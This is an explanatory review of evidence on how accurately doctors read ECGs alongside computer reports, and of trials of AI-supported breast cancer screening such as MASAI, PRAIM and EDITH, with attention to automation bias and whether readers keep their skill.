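Doctors have had computer ECG reports for much longer than radiologists have had CAD, so any loss of skill from automation should be easiest to find among ECG readers. Smulyan estimates that computers read more than 100 million ECGs a year in the United States. He considers the programs accurate on most normal ECGs but warns that they sometimes make critical errors about abnormal rhythms, pacemakers and heart attacks, so trained physicians must check every report. This check, called over-reading, protects patients only if the physician can read the tracing without the computer's help.

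### How accurately doctors read ECGs

In 2020 David Cook, So-Young Oh and Martin Pusic pooled 78 studies in which more than 10,000 medical students and doctors read ECGs. According to NEJM Journal Watch, average accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Some of the studies also measured the effect of teaching. Smith (2020), in *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?*, reports that median accuracy across all levels was 54% before teaching and 67% after it. With training, accuracy was as high as 81% for practising physicians and 88% for cardiologists.

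Doctors may do better than this in ordinary work, where many ECGs are normal and easier to read. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* (Perrichot, Vaittinada Ayar and colleagues, 2023), senior emergency physicians in and near Paris read 905 ECGs during their shifts. Cardiologists then read the same ECGs, and an expert helped to settle disagreements. The emergency physicians agreed with the final reading on 78% of all ECGs and 91% of the normal ones, but only 66% of those with a major abnormality. They recognised all nine heart attacks with a raised ST segment, though they reported about six more that the final reading did not confirm. They called three of the 49 urgent ECGs normal.

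The cardiologists were also an imperfect standard. They disagreed with the emergency physicians on 296 ECGs, and the expert agreed with the cardiologist on 150, the emergency physician on 81 and neither on 65. Some of the emergency physicians may also have seen the machine's report, so the study measures performance at work rather than strictly unaided skill.

Other recent tests found similar gaps. In *Predictors of ECG Interpretation Proficiency in Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 1,206 people, from medical students and nurses to cardiology fellows, averaged 56.4% on 30 ECGs. These participants probably include many of the 892 people in the experiment with computer reports, so the two results are not independent. In *pECGreview*, paediatric cardiology trainees and faculty made 1,460 readings of children's ECGs. About 66% of the readings were generally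 correct, and 12% missed a major abnormality or reported one that was not there.

Scores also depend heavily on the diagnosis. *Assessment of the competence in electrocardiographic interpretation among Arabic resident doctors* reports that 8% of residents misdiagnosed a heart attack, but 58% misdiagnosed complete heart block, in which no signal passes from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones. By contrast, *Assessment of electrocardiogram interpretation competency among healthcare professionals and students* found that 64% of a group of staff and students in Iran failed to identify an acute heart attack.

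### No comparable tests across the decades

To find out whether skill has declined, researchers would have to give equally difficult ECGs to similar groups of doctors over many years. Nobody seems to have done this. In *Assessments of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skill* (2022), Cook, Oh and Pusic examined the tests in 85 studies and found that researchers mostly wrote their own. Few explained how they had chosen the ECGs, and only 13 of the studies included practising physicians.

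The typical test had ten ECGs, which is too few to measure one person well. A doctor who reads 60% of ECGs correctly in the long run would score between four and eight about 90% of the time. Averaging over many doctors removes most of this luck, but not the effect of which ECGs the researchers chose. If they replaced two ECGs that 90% of doctors read correctly with two that only 30% do, the average score would fall by 12 percentage points with no change in anyone's skill. That drop is almost as large as the gap between residents and practising physicians in the 2020 meta-analysis.

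Older studies do not show that doctors ever read ECGs reliably. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research going back to 1966, found that physicians of all specialties and levels of training made frequent errors, and that cardiologists often disagreed with each other. The experienced readers in the 1983 trial were right only about half the time without the computer. A collapse from near-perfect reading is therefore unlikely, but skill could have risen or fallen by ten points without these studies showing it.

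Research on listening to the heart with a stethoscope offers a possible model for tracking ECG reading skill over time. *Cardiac auscultation skills among medical trainees* analysed 411 simulation tests at one academic medical centre and found that scores, which averaged 7.7 overall, fell by 0.15 points a year. Most of those tested were medical students, so the result is weak evidence about experienced cardiologists. It also suggests caution about blaming computers for any decline in ECG reading, because a clinical skill can apparently decline without a machine that prints the diagnosis.

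A shared test would make such a series possible for ECGs. The Iranian researchers seem to have used the same Spanish questionnaire as a Saudi study, *Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competency of Primary Health Care Physicians*. Giving it to similar doctors every few years could show whether their reading skill changes, though it is too late to measure how well doctors read ECGs before computer reports.

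### Wrong diagnoses that doctors left in place

Patient records can show how often doctors correct the computer in practice. The best-studied error is a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating regularly. The condition raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause serious bleeding.

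Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation (*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, 2004). Lindow, Kron and colleagues re-examined ECGs recorded at 31 Swedish primary care centres over several months of 2016 (*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 2019). They included every ECG that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm with the same anticoagulant treatment, but used only one ECG per patient.

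| Setting | Patients with the computer diagnosis | Patients for whom it was wrong | Wrong diagnoses the doctor left in place | Patients given inappropriate drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,085 | 382 (35%) | 92 of 382 (24%) | 39 |
| Swedish primary care | 988 | 89 (9%) | 36 of 77 with a recorded reading (47%) | At least 12 |

The hospital doctors therefore corrected 76% of the wrong diagnoses, and the Swedish primary care doctors 53%. Lindow and colleagues cite another hospital study, by Hwan Bae and colleagues, in which doctors corrected 85%. The difference is probably due more to who read the ECGs than to any change over time. The Swedish doctors asked a cardiologist for a second opinion in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time.

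An uncorrected diagnosis can affect a patient for years. In the hospital study, 90 patients had unnecessary tests and 43 had a false diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation left in their records. All 12 Swedish patients in the table received anticoagulants. None had a major bleed, and five later received a correct diagnosis, some from the regional anticoagulation service. Lindow and colleagues suggest that experts there could check the ECG of every patient who starts treatment. This would catch dangerous errors without requiring every family doctor to become an expert reader.

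Accepting a computer's wrong diagnosis is not always automation bias. Many of the Swedish ECGs were difficult to read because extra heartbeats made the rhythm irregular or interference hid the P waves. Some doctors would have misread them even without a report. In Tsai's trial, residents made the computer's mistake about half as often without its report as with it. If the same ratio held in Sweden, about half of the 36 accepted errors would have happened anyway, but this is only a rough estimate because the two groups of readers are quite different.

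Both studies started from ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they could not count the cases it missed. A missed case may be harder to catch because nothing in the report prompts the doctor to check. The cardiologist Paul Kligfield, quoted by NewYork-Presbyterian, warns that false positives and missed cases both happen and that doctors sometimes rely too much on the computer.

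### Why doctors edit fewer reports

At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians changed 42% of computer reports in 2011 and 2012 but 18% in 2023. They suggest that better software may explain the fall, since the hospital upgraded its program over those years. Physicians might also have become more willing to accept whatever the computer printed.

The yearly figures fit the software explanation poorly. The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 39% in 2017–18 to 22% in 2019–20, while the share of ECGs processed by version 22 of the program only fell from about 72% to 65%. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16, the share of reports changed rose from 31% to 48% even as more ECGs went through that newer version. Something other than the software must have mattered, and it may have been a change in who was reading, because eight physicians read more than half of the ECGs in the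 sample and the researchers could not adjust for staff turnover.

Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of computer reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. These differences don't settle the question either, because the least experienced group may have deferred to the computer or may have worked mostly in later years, when the reports were better. Experts could separate these explanations by re-reading a random sample of unchanged reports from each period and counting the errors that physicians had left uncorrected.

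Physicians still made important corrections. They removed "anterior infarct", a sign of damage to the front of the heart, from 45% of the reports that contained it. They also often added the finding of a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to dangerous rhythms. So at least some of them were examining the tracing rather than just signing the report.

### Teaching, practice and feedback

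Factors other than computer reports could also explain weak ECG reading. Medical students averaged 42% in the 2020 meta-analysis, and few could have lost the skill through years of relying on reports, because they had barely begun to practise. Their scores suggest too little teaching, although computer reports on the tracings they learned from could also have kept some from developing the skill.

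Ethiopia is a useful comparison because doctors there often had no access to ECG machines earlier in their careers. Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, found that emergency and critical care residents in Addis Ababa answered only 29% of questions correctly, and 80% of the residents considered their teaching insufficient. Poor reading can therefore occur without long exposure to computer reports. The comparison cannot show whether such exposure makes reading worse, because these residents also had less practice with ECGs of any kind.

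Kashou and colleagues found that, after adjustment for other factors, people who read more than ten ECGs a week scored about 10 points higher than those who read fewer, and people with more than five hours of training scored about 6 points higher. Years of clinical experience made no significant difference. This is some evidence against a steady loss of skill over a career, but practice could have hidden a loss by improving people's reading over the same years. The Iranian study found lower scores among people with longer work experience, which could reflect forgetting, weaker teaching in the past or different jobs.

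The link between weekly ECG volume and higher scores does not prove that practice caused those scores, because people who are good at reading ECGs may choose work that involves more of them. All the measured factors together explained only 19% of the variation between people. The evidence that teaching raises scores is stronger because many studies tested people before and after it, although scores soon after a course may reflect short-term memory.

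The evidence on feedback is weaker. Frequent expert supervision was associated with higher scores in Kashou's survey, but the association was not independent after adjustment for other factors. Supervised people may have read more ECGs or had more training. Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Physician Training for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, reviewed 59 teaching studies and found that group study worked better than studying alone, perhaps because students correct each other. Computer-assisted teaching had a small advantage over face-to-face teaching.

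These explanations also partly involve the computer. A doctor who signs a report after a glance may count it as an ECG read while getting almost no practice. Surveys of weekly ECG volume do not measure how many ECGs a doctor worked through before looking at the computer's answer.

### Standards for learning and keeping the skill

American cardiologists have relied mainly on large numbers of supervised readings. The 2001 *ACC/AHA clinical competence statement on electrocardiography and ambulatory electrocardiography* came from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other medical societies. According to GE HealthCare, it recommended at least 500 supervised readings to learn ECG reading and 100 a year to maintain the skill. The 2003 review found no evidence for any particular minimum for learning or maintaining it.

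The college's later training standard, *COCATS 4 Task Force 3* (Balady, Bufalino and colleagues, 2015), suggests about 3,000 to 3,500 readings over three years, or roughly 20 a week, but acknowledges that there is "no established threshold number". The 2001 recommendation for maintenance was two a week. If the ten-a-week dividing line in Kashou's survey is meaningful, two a week may be too few, but nobody appears to have tested this by randomly assigning doctors to different amounts of practice.

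Balady and colleagues put more weight on demonstrated ability than on the number of ECGs read. They want trainees to read most ECGs alongside an experienced teacher who can correct them immediately, and they list direct observation and ECG examinations as ways to assess competence. The national certification examination in cardiovascular disease includes a special question format for ECGs. An examination can stop someone who never learned to read ECGs from qualifying, but it can't detect a later loss of skill unless doctors retake it. The American College of Cardiology lists the ECG skills that all clinical cardiologists should keep throughout their careers, but it doesn't specify a number of readings or a test.

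Trainees also need to learn to check the computer's reports. Balady and colleagues require training in reviewing, editing and amending these reports, but they do not require ECG trainees to read the tracing before seeing the report. Such a rule would guarantee some unaided practice, but it might make those readings less accurate, since readers in the Siena experiment who answered first often kept their wrong answers after seeing correct advice. No one has tested whether the extra practice preserves skill over several years.

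### Findings that no reader can check

Deep-learning programs could reduce practice further if their reports need less correction. Chiu and colleagues cite research in which physicians made fewer major edits to AI-generated ECG reports than to standard software's. Some clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" if AI simply supplied the diagnosis, and that this would affect junior doctors most. These are predictions rather than measurements. Other interviewees thought AI could help teach the skill by highlighting the parts of the tracing behind a diagnosis.

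Newer programs can detect weak pumping and other conditions that people cannot see on a tracing. They can estimate whether the blood contains too much potassium, or whether a patient with a normal rhythm is prone to atrial fibrillation. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes human readers as generally ill-equipped to see these subtle patterns.

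Even a skilled physician cannot check such a result by over-reading the ECG. A cardiologist can confirm that the electrodes were in the right place and the signal was clean, but has to order a different test to check the result itself, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart or a blood test for potassium. A prediction of future atrial fibrillation is even harder to check, because the condition may not appear for months or years.

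In practice, doctors would mostly order these tests after a positive result. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have a weakly pumping heart, and that a program detects 85% of them and correctly clears 85% of the others. It would flag about 26 patients correctly and 146 wrongly. Ultrasound scans of all the flagged patients would reveal the false alarms, but the program would miss four or five patients with weak hearts, and a physician who looked at their ECGs might see nothing wrong either.

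Hospitals can find these misses only by also scanning some patients the program clears, or by following them over time. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* questioned whether good results in controlled studies would carry over to everyday care. The study recommends testing the programs with misplaced electrodes, poor signals, different ECG machines and conditions that are rare among the patients.

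## Trials and rollouts of AI-supported breast screening

Breast screening programmes can use cancer registries to track later diagnoses among the women they clear. Swedish researchers did this for two years in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Other studies in Sweden, Germany, Denmark and Korea have tested different ways of using the software. Programmes in these studies generally found more cancers with AI while recalling few or no additional healthy women, which CAD rarely achieved in ordinary clinics.

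### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After a radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The women and radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did.

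In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The manufacturer had calibrated the program to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. The program also labelled roughly the top 1% of mammograms "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall women with this label unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

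Radiologists could see the score from the start. On mammograms scoring 8 or above, the program also marked suspicious areas. These marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to display them only at the end of the reading. The score was therefore a concurrent aid, while the marks were used more like a second reader.

The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and they call this a "beneficial bias". They hoped the prevalence effect would reduce false recalls among low-scored mammograms and missed cancers among high-scored ones.

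Sixteen radiologists did all the reading. Eleven of them read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This largely keeps differences in skill out of the comparison, but it also means the control group's readers used AI in about half of their sessions. The trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI if this made them less careful without it, or understate the benefit if they learned from the software to recognise subtle cancers.

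### More cancers from fewer readings

The first results, published in 2023, covered 80,033 women. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Because the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, the researchers presented the results as evidence that the new method was safe.

The 2025 paper covered everyone in the trial. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), while those working without it found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms hardly differed, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. The AI group required 61,248 readings, still 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

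The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* puts a reading at 30 to 60 seconds, so the 48,444 readings saved would have taken roughly 400 to 800 hours. It found that even halving the number of readings had only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because those at breast centres have many other tasks.

Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, mainly DCIS, and none of the additional DCIS was the lowest grade. This is a better mix than in the early CAD studies, where the number of cancers detected barely changed and the share that were DCIS rose.

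The radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 women whom the software labelled extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall them. That kept false alarms down, although some of the roughly 400 women not recalled may have had cancers that were still too faint to confirm.

The advantage of AI seemed to grow during the trial. Subtracting the interim results from the final ones gives about 94 cancers among the last 13,000 women in the AI group and 58 among a similar number in the control group, or 7.2 and 4.5 per 1,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. But better use of AI can't explain why detection fell in the control group, which is partly why the gap widened.

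The fall could easily be due to chance. At the earlier rate, the control group's readers would have found about 65 cancers instead of 58. The radiologists may have been getting worse at reading without AI, but the numbers are too small to support this.

### What the interval cancers do and do not prove

MASAI's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because a higher detection rate may include cancers that might never have caused harm and so does not show that a programme is missing fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts as 82 and 93.

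This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a preset amount worse than the old one. The design suits a new method that has another advantage, here saving radiologists' time. The margin was 20%, so AI would count as non-inferior if the results ruled out a rise of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers. In a group of this size, a 20% rise would mean about 19 more interval cancers than the control group's 93.

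The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority. By the usual formula for a confidence interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit above 1.20.

The same confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release that ecancer published nevertheless states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. It also highlights 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but the paper reports that comparison only descriptively, and chance could explain it too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the 12% reduction non-significant but still concludes that AI has a role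 in screening.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures give a d′ of about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without it, so the AI group did better without a general lowering of the threshold for recall. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but more than two-thirds of it can be explained by the additional cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so finding more at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

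In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group over the two years. Randomisation should have made the number of women with cancer nearly equal in the two groups, so the difference of 65 probably reflects detection. Some of the 65 are likely to be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and finding these earlier is the purpose of screening. Others may be cancers that would never have troubled the woman, and chance may account for some. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round, and fewer large ones.

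### AI in place of one reader

ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, tested a simpler change, replacing one of the two radiologists with software. In its paired design, two radiologists and the AI assessed the same 55,581 women's mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, and that mammograms the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This let the researchers work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

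One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. Hernström and colleagues reported only 11 additional cancers. Each woman was assessed both ways, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the result.

The design also kept the AI from influencing the first readings, so the gain came from adding a reader with different strengths and from the discussion afterwards. But because two radiologists still read every mammogram, ScreenTrustCAD could not show whether radiologists would read more or less carefully if they knew software had replaced a colleague.

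### German radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM was much larger and closer to ordinary practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for that case. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

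The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these without any marks, and the software raised an alert and showed the suspicious area only if the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal.

The safety-net alert appeared for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their decision for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 had cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts. With CAD, a radiologist might review about 8,000 false marks for each additional cancer. Eisemann and colleagues believe that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alert, but the other reader might have caught some of them.

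In PRAIM, the estimated cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6%. The recall rate hardly changed, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI finds cancers that matter. Its follow-up could be as short as 200 days, so it provides no evidence on interval cancers.

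The 17.6% difference also depends heavily on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read mammograms tagged normal quickly, then switched to their usual viewer for the difficult ones, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of only about 7%. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to radiologists who used both viewers for similar cases. Several other methods gave similar results, and a check that replaced AI with a made-up "placebo" found almost no effect, as expected. The correction seems reasonable, but it would not have been necessary in a randomised trial.

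PRAIM also provides rare evidence from ordinary practice of what happens when the software is wrong. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tag may have led them to miss around 16. They typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert.

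These counts are unadjusted, and the difference is of borderline statistical significance. Readers chose which cases to read with AI, so cancers may have been rarer in one set than the other. Radiologists recalled slightly more of the normal-tagged women when they used AI (1.2% against 1.1%), so a simple reluctance to recall doesn't explain the gap. Even if the tag caused 16 misses, the safety net probably found many more cancers than that. Eisemann and colleagues write that a normal tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false recalls.

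### Denmark's rollout and Korea's single readers

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a 2024 comparison by Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues of Danish screening before and after the introduction of AI. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The share of cancers no larger than a centimetre rose from 37% to 45%. Radiologists made about a third fewer readings, which implies that roughly two in three mammograms had only one reader.

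A change in the radiologists' threshold for recall can't explain both more cancers detected and fewer false alarms. Changes in the women screened could explain part of the result, since a before-and-after comparison has no control group. For example, false alarms are most common at a first screening, so they would fall if fewer women were attending for the first time. But several things would have to change at once to produce the whole result, and its direction matches MASAI's.

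Chang, Ryu and colleagues tested AI in South Korean screening where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Their study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, followed 24,543 women. For each woman, a breast radiologist with more than ten years' experience recorded a decision before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologists found 123 cancers before seeing the result and 140 after, an increase of 13.8%, while recalls rose only from 1,100 to 1,113.

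The researchers also had radiologists who do not specialise in breast imaging read the mammograms in a simulation. These general radiologists gained more from AI than the specialists did. They found 120 cancers with it and 95 without it, but their recall rate rose from 6.3% to 6.9%. Even with AI, they found slightly fewer cancers than the specialists did alone, and they recalled many more women. The AI alone flagged 128 cancers, so the general radiologists must have dismissed some of its correct marks.

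The table compares the main results. The Danish recall rates are calculated from the published detection and false-positive rates.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without / with AI | Recall rate, without / with AI | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised; two readers or AI triage with marks | 5.0 / 6.4 | 1.9% / 2.1% | 44% fewer |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Same women; two readers or one reader plus AI | 4% more with AI | 4% fewer with AI | Half as many if adopted, before consensus meetings |
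| PRAIM | Two readers, who chose whether to use AI | 5.7 / 6.7 | 3.8% / 3.7% | No reduction |
| Danish rollout | Before and after AI | 7.0 / 8.2 | 3.1% / 2.5% | 34% fewer |
| AI-STREAM | Same reader before and after seeing AI | 5.0 / 5.7 | 4.5% / 4.5% | No reduction |

### Why AI did better than CAD

Better software is probably the main reason. CAD put several false marks on a typical examination, so radiologists learned to ignore it. They have more reason to check alerts that are rare and often right. In MASAI, the program was calibrated so that only about three in ten mammograms would score high enough to carry marks, and PRAIM's safety net alerted the radiologist for fewer than one woman in a hundred.

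The programs also did more than mark the image. In CADET II, single readers dismissed about 20 correctly marked cancers, and nobody checked their decisions. In MASAI, two radiologists read the mammograms that the AI rated most suspicious, with instructions to recall the women with the very highest scores. Triage thus added a second reader where one could help most. But it can't fully explain the increase in detection, because radiologists also found more cancers in AI-STREAM and PRAIM, where the score did not change the number of readers.

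The large American studies compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it, so CAD had to find more cancers to be useful. When the comparison is double reading, software is useful even if it only maintains detection with fewer readings. Double reading is also harder to beat, which makes MASAI's 29% increase in cancer detection more impressive. The evidence on CAD never established whether one reader using it could match double reading. In 2012, the systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* concluded that there was too little evidence to tell.

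The readers' skill may also matter. Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, while many of the American radiologists in the first large CAD study read fewer than 2,000. Experienced readers may be better at deciding which marks to accept. But CADET II also used high-volume readers, and with CAD they only matched double reading.

CAD's history is also a reason for caution about Korea's AI-STREAM study. AI-STREAM's design is much like that of Freer and Ulissey's early CAD study, which found an even larger gain that later studies of ordinary clinics did not confirm. The same design weaknesses could account for some of AI-STREAM's 17 additional cancers. Encouragingly, recalls stayed level in AI-STREAM, whereas they rose in the CAD study.

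### Objections to the trials

MASAI took place in one country, with one AI program and one make of mammography machine. The recall rate was already below 2%, so a programme that recalls far more women might see different results. The other studies partly reduce these concerns, since they used other software and readers and mostly found results in the same direction. PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers.

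An AI program can behave differently at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old British mammograms. Over 39 months of follow-up, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the cut-off. In a triage programme, such a shift could leave too many mammograms with only one reader each before anyone noticed.

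Software also changes faster than trials can finish. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. The newer version therefore seems at least as safe for triage, but no better at flagging cancers that radiologists miss.

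Critics also point out that MASAI's radiologists were experienced, which the researchers list as a limitation. PRAIM did not exclude less experienced readers, but it did not report their results separately. The Korean simulation suggests that less experienced readers would find more cancers with AI but also raise more false alarms. The readings in that simulation had no effect on patients, and people may read differently when their decisions do.

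Two years of follow-up is long enough to count interval cancers but too short to measure overdiagnosis or deaths. Kristina Lång of Lund University, who led MASAI, wants to study the same women's next screening rounds. She told ecancer that programmes need continuous monitoring to see how the effect of AI might "vary over time". Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

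### EDITH, the British trial

The largest trial so far, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), has only just started. Its planned enrolment is about 660,000 women at around 30 British centres. Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), describes the trial's launch in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 with £10 million of public funding. One of the trial's leaders is Fiona Gilbert, now at Cambridge, who also led CADET II. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in early December that recruitment had begun.

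EDITH randomises whole clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day is in the same group. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arrangements, each used on about a third of the days:

- Two people read each mammogram without AI, as now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and AI then acts as the second reader.
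- AI scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they know the score. Mammograms with very high scores always go to arbitration.

A human arbitrator or panel settles disagreements in all three. Each centre will use one AI program, assigned at random from several, which addresses the objection that MASAI tested a single product. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will also run the competing programs on the same stored mammograms.

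The trial's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers will look for a difference of at least one detected cancer per 1,000 women. With about 220,000 women in each group, that would be a difference of about 220 cancers, compared with 76 in MASAI. They will accept AI on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and recruitment runs until November 2028, so EDITH will take years to answer the question MASAI left open. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not relieve the present shortage of radiologists.

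EDITH's secondary outcomes include "reader behaviour and performance". The researchers plan to examine how these vary with the AI program and its cut-off, the length of a batch of mammograms, the time spent on the task, and the reader's experience and reading volume. This could show, for instance, whether readers are more likely to follow a low AI score late in a long session.

### Readers and software measured together

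All the headline results measure people and software working together. MASAI's 80.5% sensitivity reflects the software's score and marks, one or two radiologists and sometimes a consensus meeting. A radiologist could become worse at finding cancers alone while the programme's results stayed the same or improved, because the software might make up for the loss.

Several of the studies included unaided readings, but the researchers used them as a baseline for judging the AI, not to track whether individual readers changed. MASAI's control group read without AI throughout, AI-STREAM's radiologists recorded a decision before seeing the AI's results, and ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists read without seeing them. The study periods were also short. Eisemann and colleagues note that PRAIM took place while radiologists were still learning to use the software, and that their behaviour might change as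 they get used to it. As of early December 2026, none of these studies had reported how well radiologists read without AI after years of using it.

EDITH could come closer because its readers will keep reading without AI on about a third of clinic days for up to about two years, so the researchers could follow each person's unaided decisions over time. They would need baseline records from before a centre joined, because the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes an initial period in which readers get used to seeing AI results. Stable unaided performance would be only partly reassuring, since the trial gives readers regular practice without AI that a full rollout would take away.

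## Reading volume and skill when AI takes over part of the reading

If AI removes 44% of the readings, as it did in MASAI, each reader may get much less practice. No study appears to have followed readers whose volume fell because of AI. The available studies compare people who read many mammograms with people who read few. Low-volume readers tend to recall more healthy women, but in most large studies they find about as many cancers as high-volume readers.

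### Comparisons of high-volume and low-volume readers

In the best-known comparison, *Improving the accuracy of mammography* (2002), Laura Esserman and colleagues gave the same test set of 60 cases to 194 high-volume British radiologists and to 60 American radiologists with high, medium or low volumes. They compared sensitivity at a specificity of 90%, which removes differences in caution. The British radiologists caught 78.5% of the cancers, compared with 75.6% for high-volume Americans, 70.2% for medium-volume Americans and 64.8% for low-volume Americans. These figures give a d′ of about 2.07 for the British group and 1.66 for the low-volume Americans. However, the cases came from the British programme's self-assessment scheme, so the British radiologists were used to this kind of test.

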